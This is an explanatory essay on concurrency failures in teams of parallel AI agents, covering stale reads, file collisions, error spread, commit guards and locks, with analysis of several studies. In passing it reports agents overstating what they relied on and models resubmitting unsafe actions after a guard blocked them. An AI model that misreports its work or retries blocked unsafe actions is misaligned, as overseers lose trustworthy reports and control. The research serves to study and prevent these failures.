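Amazon made each update to a record a transaction, so two Enactors could not garble the same record by writing at once. But the transaction did not cover the check that justified the write, and by the time the first Enactor wrote, the result of its check was stale.

The arrows show the same thing. The first Enactor has to come before the second because it made its check before the second applied the newer plan, but it also has to come after the second because it overwrote that plan. If the Enactors had run one after the other, in either order, the newer plan would have stayed in place, because the check would have stopped an old plan that came late.

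The record went empty at 11:48 PM Pacific time. The Enactors could not repair it because losing the active plan had left their system unable to apply further updates. Engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 AM. By then the fault had spread to services that were not involved in the race.

EC2, which rents out virtual servers, was one of them. Its management software holds a lease on every physical machine and must renew it every few minutes by checking in. The check-in needed DynamoDB, so the leases ran out one after another for more than two and a half hours. Servers that were already running carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each retry added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers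 began restarting the management software at 4:14 AM and had restored all the leases by 5:28.

That led to a backlog of network settings, which left new servers without working connections. Load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, ran health checks on those servers too early. The checks alternately failed and passed, so the load balancers kept taking healthy machines out of service and putting them back. Engineers switched off part of that automatic response at 9:36 AM. The main disruption ended at 2:20 PM, almost twelve hours after the address record was correct again, and some database clusters did not recover until the following morning.

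Amazon disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race before turning them on again. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which would slow a cascade regardless of its cause.

AWS calls the clash between the two Enactors unlikely because it required an abnormal delay between a check and the write that relied on it. Language-model agents often take minutes to get from a check to the write, so long delays are normal for them.

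### How common are these failures?

Yang and colleagues say that concurrency accounts for a substantial share of failures in multi-agent systems. They base this partly on a figure of 36.9% from an audit called MAST. They list the figure under "inter-agent misalignment" and attribute it to stale reads and inconsistent state. Lyu and colleagues use the figure similarly, saying that the category includes agents that act on the same resource without knowing of each other.

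The audit itself offers little support for this. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. Inter-agent misalignment made up 36.94% of the failures they recorded, and it consists of six codes:

| Code | What the agent did | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | Acted differently from its own reasoning | 13.98% |
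| Failure to ask for clarification | Went ahead although something was unclear | 11.65% |
| Task derailment | Drifted away from the goal | 7.15% |
| Conversation reset | Started the discussion over without reason | 2.33% |
| Information withholding | Kept back something a teammate needed | 1.66% |
| Ignored input | Disregarded what a teammate had told it | 0.17% |

None of the six codes covers concurrency. The largest describes an agent that contradicts its own reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. The second largest applies only when something is visibly unclear, and a stale read looks clear to the agent that relies on it. These two codes make up more than two-thirds of the category.

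Some of the remaining failures could also be timing failures. An annotator might have recorded agent C, which moved the database to the wrong server, as ignoring input. But information withholding and ignored input, the categories where a late message would most naturally be recorded, together make up only 1.83% of failures. The audit also included MetaGPT, which Lyu and colleagues cite as an example of a framework that runs one agent at a time, so its agents' actions could not interleave badly.

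So the 36.94% figure cannot support the claim. It also doesn't show that concurrency failures are rare, because Cemri and colleagues had no category for them, and most of the systems that companies now run in parallel are newer than the audit.

Yang and colleagues also draw on Silo-Bench, a test of how well agents coordinate when each holds part of the information. In that test, 37.2% of failures were premature submissions and 29.9% were failures to reach consensus. Premature submission is a timing problem, since an agent answers before its teammates' information has arrived, but the agent may still be at fault. If it knows it needs a teammate's data and answers without it, it has made an ordinary mistake.

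Lyu and colleagues have the most direct measurement, from tests they built to produce conflicts. They took five tasks from each of two existing benchmarks, one for office work and one for repairing live services, wrote a second agent's task to clash with each, and ran each of the ten pairs ten times. With no coordination, only 13% of the trials ended correctly, which shows that agents seldom escape a conflict unaided once their tasks collide. Neither these trials nor the original benchmarks, whose tasks never compete for the same object, can show how often tasks collide in ordinary work.

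Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument still needs testing on real workloads. They propose benchmarks that vary how often agents need the same resource and count conflicts separately from other errors. A benchmark that reports only a success rate would not distinguish a broken import caused by a stale read from one caused by bad programming.

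## Why do more parallel agents raise the risk?

The number of pairs that can clash grows much faster than the number of agents. Two agents form one pair, five form ten, and sixteen form 120. In general, n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each new agent also changes shared files while the others are working, and it can carry their mistakes into its own work.

### The chance that two agents change the same file

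Suppose a project has M files and each of n agents changes w of them, chosen at random. Any one of agent B's files has a w/M chance of also being on agent A's list. B has w files, so the chance that A and B have none in common is about (1 − w/M)^w. When w is much smaller than M, this is close to exp(−w²/M). Multiplying that chance over all the pairs gives the chance that nobody overlaps, and subtracting the result from one gives

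P(at least one overlap) ≈ 1 − exp(−n(n − 1)w² / 2M)

The table uses M = 1,000 and w = 5, so each pair adds 0.025 to the exponent.

| Agents | Pairs | Two agents change the same file | One agent changes a file that another reads or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.5% | 12% |
| 5 | 10 | 22% | 71% |
| 10 | 45 | 68% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 120 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Sixteen agents change at most 80 of the 1,000 files, yet at least two of them almost always change the same file. With eight agents, the chance of an overlap is already even. The same arithmetic, with M = 365 and w = 1, produces the "birthday paradox", in which a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday.

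The last column also counts reads, because a stale read requires only one agent to write. Zilles and Rajwar (2007), in *Brief Announcement*, analyzed this case for transactions running in parallel on a computer's processors. If each transaction reads α further items for every item it writes, w² in the formula becomes (1 + 2α)w². The 1 covers conflicts between two writes, and the 2α covers conflicts between A's writes and B's reads and between B's writes and A's reads. In the ordinary programs they traced, α was about 2, which makes conflicts five times as likely per pair. The table uses that value, but coding agents probably read more than two files for each one they change.

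Measurements also show conflicts growing with the number of pairs. In *Transactional Memory and the Birthday Paradox*, Zilles and Rajwar replayed memory records from a real program and found that four parallel transactions conflicted almost six times as often as two. The formula predicts a factor of six while conflicts are rare, since four transactions form six pairs and two form only one. But the test favors the formula, because they removed the genuine conflicts and counted only false ones, which arose when a small lookup table assigned two unrelated addresses to the same slot. Those assignments are close to random, as the formula assumes. They do mention earlier work on databases that found a similar squared relationship between a transaction's size and its genuine conflicts.

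Real agents choose some files more often than others, because most projects have a few central files, such as a settings file or a list of installed packages, that many tasks touch. Suppose each agent makes one of its five changes in a group of ten central files and the other four elsewhere. With five agents, at least two will change the same file more than two-thirds of the time, compared with 22% when every file is equally likely to be chosen. If a coordinator instead gives each agent its own files, the chance of two agents changing the same file falls to zero, however many agents there are.

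The formula also assumes that each new agent adds five changes. When a team splits a fixed job, each agent has less to do as the team grows. If the job requires 80 random changes, two agents making 40 each overlap about 80% of the time, and sixteen agents making five each overlap 95% of the time. Most of the steep growth in the table therefore comes from the additional work.

In the slides for their position paper, Yang and colleagues say that the probability of a conflict approaches 1 as agents are added, however good the model is. The formula gives the same result if M and w stay fixed and the agents pick their files independently. In the paper itself, however, Yang and colleagues exempt systems whose agents work on separate inputs. An overlap also doesn't always cause a failure. If A saves a file before B opens it, both can change it safely.

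### How thinking time widens the window

Whether an overlap does harm depends largely on how long an agent holds an old copy. Suppose an agent reads a file, thinks for a time T and then saves its new version. If each of the other n − 1 agents changes that file at random moments, at an average rate λ, then

P(the copy goes stale before the save) = 1 − exp(−λ(n − 1)T)

Here λ(n − 1)T is the average number of changes that the other agents make during the wait, and exp(−λ(n − 1)T) is the chance that they make none. The next table assumes a busy file that each agent changes once an hour, and compares two minutes of thinking with a two-millisecond database transaction.

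| Agents | Stale after two minutes | Stale after two milliseconds | Stale saves per hour, two-minute edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3% | 1 in 1,800,000 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 12% | 1 in 450,000 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 26% | 1 in 200,000 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 39% | 1 in 120,000 | 6.3 |

The agent's window is 60,000 times as long as the transaction's. A team of sixteen agents would therefore run into a conflict on this file about every ten minutes, whereas conflicts between transactions would be rare enough for a database designer to handle by retrying.

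The last column multiplies each agent's risk by the number of agents, since all of them are editing. Going from two agents to sixteen, an eightfold increase, raises the number of stale saves about 95-fold.

Yang and colleagues suggest faster inference as one way to shorten the window. This works if people or ordinary programs make the other changes, but less well if the whole team of agents speeds up. Agents that think twice as fast also save twice as often, so T halves, λ doubles, and the risk per edit stays the same.

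Collisions are also more likely than the formula suggests, because it assumes random timing, while agents that start together on related tasks tend to reach the same files at about the same time. An agent that rereads the file just before saving cuts T from minutes to seconds, but only if it also reconsiders its work when the file has changed.

### Collisions in real coding teams

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports collisions in teams of up to five agents. Each team ran on one model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and worked on twenty small programming tasks, such as the parts of a mathematics library. In one experiment the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, and in another the agents talked among themselves and chose their own.

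Agents that chose their own tasks edited the same file at the same time, replaced files that teammates had finished in earlier rounds, and started tasks before the code they depended on existed. Their median run failed 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 when the researchers assigned the tasks. Their median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, while teams with assigned tasks reached 1.36 times.

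This comparison shows that collisions do damage, but it pools teams of different sizes, so it can't confirm the growth in the tables. The paper does report that in self-organizing teams, message count and token use rose as agents joined, while speed did not change significantly.

Parallel agents can give a disappointing speedup even when they don't collide. By Amdahl's law, s workers can speed up a job by at most a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the share of the work they can do in parallel. Five agents can finish a job up to 3.6 times as fast if p is 0.9, but only 1.2 times as fast if p is 0.2. Adding more agents keeps raising the risk of collision even after the speedup has leveled off.

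### More readers for every mistake

Team size also affects how a false claim spreads. In the contagion model of Xie and colleagues, an error grows when βρ(A) > δ, where β is the chance of adopting it from one colleague and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. In a fully connected team, every agent reads n − 1 others. If all of them hold the claim with the same small probability, applying the matrix A multiplies that probability by n − 1. So ρ(A) = n − 1, and the condition becomes

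β(n − 1) > δ

Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, so agents are fairly skeptical and drop half of their false beliefs each round. In a team of five, β(n − 1) is 0.4, which is below δ, so the error dies out. In a team of ten it is 0.9, which is above δ, so the error spreads even though each agent is as careful as before.

With the values that Xie and colleagues measured in fully connected teams of five (β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025), an error spreads in a team of any size, and it spreads faster in a larger one. After two rounds, each agent that started without the claim holds it with probability 0.73 in a team of five and 0.94 in a team of sixteen. A star layout, where agents communicate only with a central one, slows the spread because ρ(A) is then the square root of n − 1. For sixteen agents, that is 3.9, compared with 15 in a fully connected team.

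These results assume that β and δ stay fixed as the team grows, which nobody has shown. An agent working with fifteen others may attend less to each, which would lower β. If β fell in proportion to 1/(n − 1), adding agents would not raise the risk. A larger team might also contain an agent that spots the error, though copies of one model tend to miss the same errors.

### What does an error amplification of 17.2 mean?

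The most quoted figures on this subject come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025), which compared a single agent with four kinds of team. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who tested whether models make the same mistakes.) In independent teams, three agents worked alone, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralized teams, a coordinator directed three agents and checked their work. In decentralized teams, three agents debated with each other. Hybrid teams combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents. The study tested 260 configurations across up to nine models and six benchmarks.

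Kim and colleagues report that errors were amplified 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralized ones. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of how much extra work, in tokens, coordination failures caused relative to a single agent. They don't show that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes.

Three agents can waste more than three times as much work as one agent, because one wrong assumption can lead to a long series of useless steps. If each agent made as many mistakes as one agent working alone, the number of mistakes would only triple, but the extra work they cause has no such limit. For example, if a single agent wastes 100 tokens on a mistake and three agents waste about 570 tokens each, the three together waste about 17 times as much.

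The paper's other measures of error are far smaller. In every row of the table, the value for a single agent is 1.0. The second row is calculated from the paper's average success rates, and the third from its figures for the change in factual errors.

| Measure | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work from coordination failures | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
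| Failed tasks | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Factual errors | 1.05 | 0.77 (average of all three) | 0.77 (average of all three) | 0.77 (average of all three) |

Independent teams therefore failed 18% more tasks than a single agent and made about 5% more factual errors. The other three kinds of team made fewer factual errors than a single agent but completed about as many tasks. Kim and colleagues report that teams fail about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, which fits only the independent teams in this table.

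The 17.2 figure is also hard to interpret as a cascade. Independent agents never read each other's output, so one agent's mistake cannot enter another's context. The paper's error classification lists their coordination failure rate as 0% because they do not coordinate. The paper describes the amplification measure only in words, without a formula that would resolve this. The safer reading is that unchecked work reached the final answer more often when nobody compared the outputs.

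Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict how well a configuration would perform. It explained about 37% of the variation in held-out results (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler equation, using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached an R² of 0.360, so everything else, including error amplification, added 0.013. Amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658), but this was a weak test because the researchers used a single amplification value for each architecture across all six benchmarks.

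### From +80.8% to −70.0%

The effect of adding agents averaged close to zero (−0.3%) but varied widely by task. On a benchmark of financial research, centralized teams raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, a test of planning in the game Minecraft, independent teams lowered the average score from 0.568 to 0.170, a relative fall of 70.0%.

The transcripts suggest that the reason is how well each task divides among agents. A financial question can be split into company filings, news and business operations, with one agent researching each and a coordinator combining the findings. A single agent tended to run out of steps before it had covered them all. In PlanCraft, one agent built a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the stones and craft the wall. A team of agents assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another,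 although every agent could see the inventory, and only a third agent did necessary work.

All the systems had the same total budget, so adding agents left less for each. This makes the comparison of architectures fair, but customers usually run a team to spend more on a problem. The results show what happens when a team divides a fixed budget, and are weaker evidence of what it could do with a larger one.

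These results are also weak evidence about large teams, because most teams had only three working agents. In a smaller test with up to nine, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with more. Decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents. Based on its small teams, the paper estimates that ten agents would need 157 turns of reasoning, compared with 7.2 for one, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

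### What it costs to combine information

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger teams, of up to 100 agents. Each agent received part of the data for a problem, such as a few numbers from a long list, and had to work with the others until it could submit the complete answer. The benchmark has 30 problems at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, agents pool simple results, for example to find the largest number. At the middle level, they mostly need information from their neighbors in a line. At the hardest level, which includes sorting the whole list, any agent may need information from any other.

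The researchers also gave a single agent all the data. They define the relative coordination cost as the share of its success rate that the team loses:

Cost = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)

With two agents on the hardest problems, the team succeeded 41% of the time and the single agent 80%, so the cost was 1 − 41/80, or 49%. These are the costs for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI:

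| Agents | Pooling results | Exchange with neighbors | Exchange with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 5 | 30% | 33% | 70% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 20 | 24% | 62% | 84% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

The performance loss relative to a single agent rises with team size, though not at every step. The single-agent comparison matters because the amount of data grew with the team. With 100 agents' worth of data, a single agent solved only 10% of the hardest problems, so the 100% loss in the last row means a fall from 10% to zero. Each configuration ran only once.

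The size of the drop in performance is less certain than the trend. The team results behind the table average 61.7% for two agents, but the paper's overall summary lists 34.4% for the same model and team size. If the lower number is right, coordination lowers performance considerably more than the table shows.

Some agents answered too soon. In one run with 100 agents, an agent that had heard from only 28 of them submitted 208 when the answer was 114. In another run, the agents submitted twelve different answers to the same question. About 45% of the runs that Liu and colleagues classified had at least one of these two problems. Yang and colleagues attribute 67.1% of failures to concurrency, but they got that figure by adding the rates for the two problems, which counts 67 runs twice because they had both. The rates are also shares of all the classified runs, including 153 successes, rather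 than of failures alone.

In large teams, agents also no longer messaged every teammate. Based on the published message densities, agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 sent about 3 messages each in teams of two, 14 in teams of 20, and only 14 in teams of 100. A team of 100 was therefore far from fully connected, so ρ(A) should grow more slowly than n − 1. Sparse messaging limits the spread of errors, but it also leaves agents without facts they need.

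Having a leader did not solve this. On the hardest problems, a third of the runs without a leader succeeded, but no run succeeded when one agent became the main recipient of messages. Liu and colleagues think the volume of data overwhelmed the leader. A coordinator that can check errors in a team of three can become a bottleneck in a team of 100.

### When more agents help

The comparison in Silo-Bench favors the single agent. A share of the data averaged only 312 tokens, so 100 shares would usually fit easily into each model's 128,000-token context. The case for using a team is stronger when the material is too long for one context or would take too long to read in sequence.

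Parallel agents also do well when one success is enough. If an approach has a 5% chance of solving a problem, sixteen attempts have a 56% chance of producing at least one solution. This assumes that the attempts fail independently and that someone can recognize the right answer. OpenAI's teams on the Navier–Stokes problem used this advantage.

Adding agents can make a search more likely to find something, but it can also make a large assembled product less likely to work, because every part must be right. If each agent does its part correctly 99% of the time, a job with 16 essential parts succeeds 85% of the time, and one with 100 succeeds only 37% of the time.

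Independent tasks also let agents finish faster by working in parallel. In experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, preassigned teams sped up most on jobs where eighteen of the twenty tasks were independent, and almost not at all on the most sequential jobs. Cursor has run hundreds of coding agents on a single project. The number of agents is a poor guide to risk unless we also know what they share.

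### Do newer models change the pattern?

Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 100 web research questions. With the older models, independent teams had scored 35% below a single agent there, in relative terms. The newer models give a more mixed picture:

| Model | Single agent | Independent team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% |
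| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% |

Working independently still lowered GPT-5.2's score, but the two Gemini models gained two and four questions out of 100, which could be chance. The best teams brought larger gains for the Gemini models, at 14 questions each. The prediction equation ranked the hybrid design first for all three models, but another design scored higher each time.

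Stronger models may also leave teams less room to improve on a single agent. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent solved about 45% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the single agents averaged 52% and every kind of team did slightly worse. As models improve, single agents should pass that 45% level on more kinds of tasks, although people will also give them harder ones that a single agent still struggles with.

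Better models could weaken some of the causes of failure. They might check another agent's claim before relying on it (lowering β), reread a file before saving (lowering T), or change fewer files to do the same job (lowering w). But the number of pairs of agents would still grow as n(n − 1)/2, and another agent could still save a file between the reread and the write. The agents that overwrote each other's work in the study by Mieczkowski and colleagues ran on GPT-5.2 and models of about the same age. None of these studies covers the models released in late 2026.

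## Which steps must run one at a time?

Most of an agent's work can safely overlap with other agents' work. The exceptions are critical steps, actions on shared state that go wrong if another agent acts partway through. When the agent added a discount rule to billing.py, the critical step lasted from when it read the file until it saved the new version, including the two minutes of thinking in between.

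### The read-write test

Two tasks are independent if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. Let R_A be the set of things task A reads and W_A the set of things it writes, with R_B and W_B the same for task B. The tasks are independent when both of these sets are empty:

W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B) and W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A)

Here ∪ combines two sets and ∩ keeps only what they have in common.

In an example from the UT Austin slides, one agent reads the parser's tests and changes src/parser.py while another reads an outline and writes docs/api.md. Both sets are empty, so the agents can work at the same time. In the slides' conflicting example, A changes the interface file src/api.py and B writes tests for it. The left-hand set contains src/api.py but the right-hand set is empty, so a developer who checked only the right-hand set would miss the conflict.

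Even then, only the steps that depend on src/api.py can be critical, so B can set up its testing tools while A is still changing the interface.

### Why agents make the test hard to apply

The test needs a list of reads and writes, but an agent decides what to open and change as it works. Lyu and colleagues point out that this often makes it impossible to know an agent's writes in advance. An agent told to fix a failing test might change the test, the program or a settings file nobody had considered.

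Reads cause the opposite problem, because there are too many of them. Agents search whole code repositories and list every object in a cluster, so their reads overlap with almost everything that other agents write. Most of these overlaps are harmless. If one agent scans a log file and another then adds a line to it, the test reports a conflict even though nothing has gone wrong.

Comparing only the agents' writes isn't enough to determine which steps must run one at a time. In the Kubernetes case, the two agents' writes never overlapped, but the canary ended up on the bad image.

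It is also hard to work out afterwards what an agent relied on. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) explains that most of the reads missing from agents' web traffic were references to records the agent had fetched earlier and still had in its context. A log of the whole session included 99.8% of the records agents reported using. But the agents overstated what they had used. A language-model judge rejected 32% of their reports, and a human reviewer rejected 49%.

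People can also declare each task's files before the agents start. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) takes this approach and leaves automatic prediction of those files as an open problem. In one of its tests, none of the five agents strayed outside its assigned files. This is a small sample. Even if each agent had a 45% chance of straying, all five would stay within their files in about one test in twenty.

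### Two agents and one refund budget

Suppose two support agents share a refund budget of $100, and each wants to pay $80 to a different customer.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the budget: $100 | Reads the budget: $100 | $100 |
| 10:01 | Decides that $80 fits | Decides that $80 fits | $100 |
| 10:02 | Pays customer 1 | | $20 |
| 10:03 | | Pays customer 2 | −$60 |

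A lock on the budget works if it covers both the check and the payment. B then waits for A, reads $20 and refuses the refund. If the lock covered only the subtraction, each agent would subtract correctly and the budget would still end at −$60. Locks on the customer records would not help, because A would lock customer 1, B would lock customer 2, and neither would have to wait.

The agents don't need to hold the lock while they think. The refund tool can take the lock, read the balance again and either pay or refuse, all within milliseconds.

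Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe the same problem with transfers from separate accounts that share one team budget. They call it stale authorization, because the system acts on an approval after the facts behind it have changed. A scripted test without language models attempted 256 transfers against a budget that could cover 50. When the budget check and the transfer were separate operations, about 80 transfers went through. Every method that protected the check and the transfer together allowed exactly 50.

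A single system-wide lock was one of the methods that worked, but it makes teams with separate budgets wait for each other. Peng and Wu spread transfers across 16 scopes, such as team budgets, and gave each transfer 10 milliseconds of work. The system handled 86 transfers a second when it locked only the relevant scope, compared with 53 under the system-wide lock. Without the added work, the system-wide lock was slightly faster.

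### Four kinds of critical step

- Claiming something unique. Two agents look at a task list, see that task 7 is free and both start it.
- Checking a condition and then acting on it. The refund budget is one example. Another is the Amazon outage, in which a program checked that its plan was the newest and applied it long after that had stopped being true.
- Changing several things that must agree. In one of Muku's tests, an agent replaced an invoice field in dollars with one in cents while another agent wrote code that used the old field. The two files merged without a conflict, but without coordination the combined program failed in all 15 runs with Claude Opus 4.8.
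- Doing something that nobody can undo. Two agents see the same unanswered complaint, and each emails the customer a different offer. A team can repair a bad file afterwards, but it can't unsend an email, so the check has to come first and still be true when the email goes out.

A step can be of more than one kind. Paying a refund depends on a condition and may also be impossible to reverse.

### Steps that can overlap

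Agents can add separate findings to a list at the same time if the tool appends each one in a single operation. The order may vary, but the list will contain every finding. If each agent instead reads the whole list and saves a new version, one agent can overwrite another's finding, which is called a lost update.

Decisions are harder to merge than findings. In Khan's example, two agents write "use PostgreSQL" and "use DynamoDB" (two database systems) into the same design, and no merge can follow both. In tests where several agents wrote to one shared record, keeping every contribution left contradictions in all the results, while letting later writes replace earlier ones left them in 85.6%.

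Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, give an exact test for when operations can overlap, called invariant confluence. An invariant is a rule the data must always obey, such as "the budget never falls below zero". Two copies of the data start from the same valid state and change separately, each obeying the invariant, until they reach states D_i and D_j. The operations are invariant confluent if, for any valid starting state, the merged state D_i ⊔ D_j always obeys the invariant too.

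The refund budget fails this test. Suppose two copies of the budget start at $100 and an $80 refund is paid from each. Both copies now hold a valid balance of $20, but merging them applies both refunds and gives −$60. Adding money to the budget passes, because it can't make a valid balance negative.

Bailis and colleagues prove that a system that must answer every request, and whose copies must eventually agree, can keep a rule without coordination exactly when its operations are invariant confluent. This means that if separate changes each keep the rule, the merged result does too. When two changes are valid separately but break the rule together, neither copy can detect the problem without communicating with the other.

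| Rule | Operation | Is coordination needed? |
|---|---|---|
| No two employees share an ID | Add an employee with a chosen ID | Yes |
| No two employees share an ID | Let the system pick any unused ID | No, if each server has its own range |
| A balance stays above a minimum | Add to it | No |
| A balance stays above a minimum | Subtract from it | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Add an employee | No |
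| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department and all its employees | No |

Agents with separate ID ranges don't need to coordinate over IDs, and a similar split works for a refund budget. If two agents each get $50 of the budget, they can't overspend it. But neither can pay an $80 refund, although the full budget could cover one.

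Coordinating only where necessary can make a system much faster. Ten of the twelve rules in TPC-C, a standard database benchmark based on order processing, need no coordination. A prototype built on this analysis processed the benchmark's main type of transaction 25 times as fast as earlier systems.

The analysis protects only the rules that someone has written down. When the rules may be incomplete, Bailis and colleagues recommend falling back on serializable transactions. They also assume the operations are known in advance. Agents usually meet this assumption because their tools are known even when their plans aren't, so a developer can check the refund tool against the budget rule once, whichever agent later calls it.

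### A changed record can leave an action safe

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares different commit guards, its term for last-moment checks on whether an agent's action should go ahead. The study covers sixteen operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job, granting someone access and deleting a file.

For each operation, the researchers paired changes that made it unsafe with similar changes that didn't. Suppose an agent is about to release a data snapshot that has passed validation and is at version 17. The version would rise to 18 if the snapshot failed a new validation or if someone only updated an audit field, but only the failed validation would make the release unsafe.

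The experiment ran scripted actions on a real PostgreSQL database and timed another change to occur just before the write. It tested each guard on 3,520 decisions, including 1,600 with a harmless change and 1,600 with a harmful one.

| What the software checks | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 45.5% |
| The conditions, but in a separate operation before the write | 0% | 45.5% |
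| Whether anything in the system has changed | 45.5% | 0% |
| Whether the record that the agent read has changed | 36.4% | 0% |
| Whether the action's conditions still hold, as part of the write | 0% | 0% |
| The same, but with permission checked earlier in another system | 0% | 9.1% |

The percentages are shares of all 3,520 decisions. Blocking on any change therefore stopped every harmless case, and blocking on a changed record stopped 80% of them.

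These rates depend on the test's even mix of harmless and harmful changes. In another experiment, where other programs changed records at random times, the record check wrongly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of those changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. Checking the conditions in a separate operation led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, far fewer than in the earlier test, because changes rarely landed in the short gap between the check and the write.

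The record check also depends on where the version number comes from. Zheng and colleagues tested the check on 3,456 actions proposed by three small language models. When the guard used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when it used the number recorded by the software that served the read. In 43.7% of its requests, one model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes that wrong number matched the newly changed record.

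The guard that checked conditions made no errors in the main test, but it can only check the conditions on its list. When the researchers tried five dangers that weren't on the list, it missed all of them in every trial. In one, an agent deleted a file just after another program had started to rely on it. In another, much like the refund problem, an agent added workers to a job after the shared quota had run out. The record check caught the other three dangers but missed these two, because the change was in a different table.

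Adding the missing condition did not always prevent errors. Even when the delete operation checked for programs that relied on the file, it went wrong in all 100 trials where another program was registering its use of the file at the same time. The database could answer the query from a snapshot taken before the registration was complete. The errors stopped when both programs had to lock the file's record before checking or changing anything.

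The wording of a refusal also affects what agents do next. After a harmful change, models resubmitted the unsafe action 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. That rate was 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value.

### Policies, evidence and permissions go stale too

The facts that justify an action are often stored outside the record that the action changes. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and then waits for approval. (This is a different group from the Lyu and colleagues who developed CoAgent.) The refund is still allowed if the limit drops to £90, but not if it drops to £50. Both drops are version conflicts, meaning that something the agent read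 has changed. Only the drop to £50 is also a decision conflict, because it removes the justification for the refund.

In this example, the limit is stored in a policy record, and the refund changes an order record. The researchers repeated a scripted sequence 100 times in which the limit fell after the software had checked it. A final check of the order alone let all 100 refunds through, while a final check of both records stopped them all. The broader check works only if someone has recorded that the refund depends on the limit. When the researchers randomly left out that link in 10% of trials, about 10% of unsafe refunds went through.

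*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) extends the argument to evidence and permission. Its example is a purchasing agent that relies on stock levels, a supplier's certificate, a spending policy and a manager's approval. The issuer can revoke the certificate without altering the file, so checking the file for changes would miss the revocation. PostgreSQL's strictest mode puts the database's own reads and writes in order but doesn't cover these outside facts. In tests where the certificate, policy or approval had gone stale, it accepted every purchase order.

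He and Yu propose having trusted software record everything the agent sees. Just before the write, the software rechecks those inputs and keeps them from changing until the write is complete. A strict version rejects the action if any input has changed, while a "compatible" version accepts the action if it satisfies the current rules. When a fifth of the actions had a changed input, the strict version completed 80.1% of all actions and the compatible version completed 92.8%. The checks added an average of 3.22 milliseconds, compared with 1.4 seconds of simulated thinking.

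He and Yu report no unsafe approvals, but one of their cases contradicts this. An order for 60 units arrives when existing exposure is 45 and the new cap is 80. The paper treats 60 + 45 as within the cap and counts all 100 approvals as correct, but the sum is 105, so the compatible check should have rejected the order every time. This also casts doubt on the 92.8% figure, since some of those extra approvals could be similar errors.

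An access token may still work after the task it was meant for has ended, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes as authorization decay. Asking people to approve every step again is also risky, because tired users start granting broad permissions to avoid the requests. Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that notices and status tools help agents respect changes in permission. But someone can revoke permission after the agent last checks it, so the service that carries out the action must check it too.

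Human approval lengthens the gap between checking a budget and spending from it. A payment may fit the budget when an agent requests it, but other agents may have spent the money by the time a manager approves it. Peng and Wu tested this with competing payments that arrived during a one-second wait for approval. Rechecking the budget after the wait prevented overspending but invalidated every pending approval. Reserving the money when the request went to the manager kept every approval valid and let the software reject competing payments immediately.

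## How do locks and semaphores make a step run alone?

A lock protects a shared refund budget by making every other agent wait while one checks the balance and pays. The classic tool for this is the semaphore, which Edsger Dijkstra described in 1965 in *Cooperating sequential processes*.

### Wait and signal

A semaphore is a counter that never falls below zero. Programs can change it only through two operations, which Dijkstra named P and V and which most programmers now call wait and signal:

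```
wait(s):
    if s > 0:  s = s - 1     (test and subtraction in one indivisible step)
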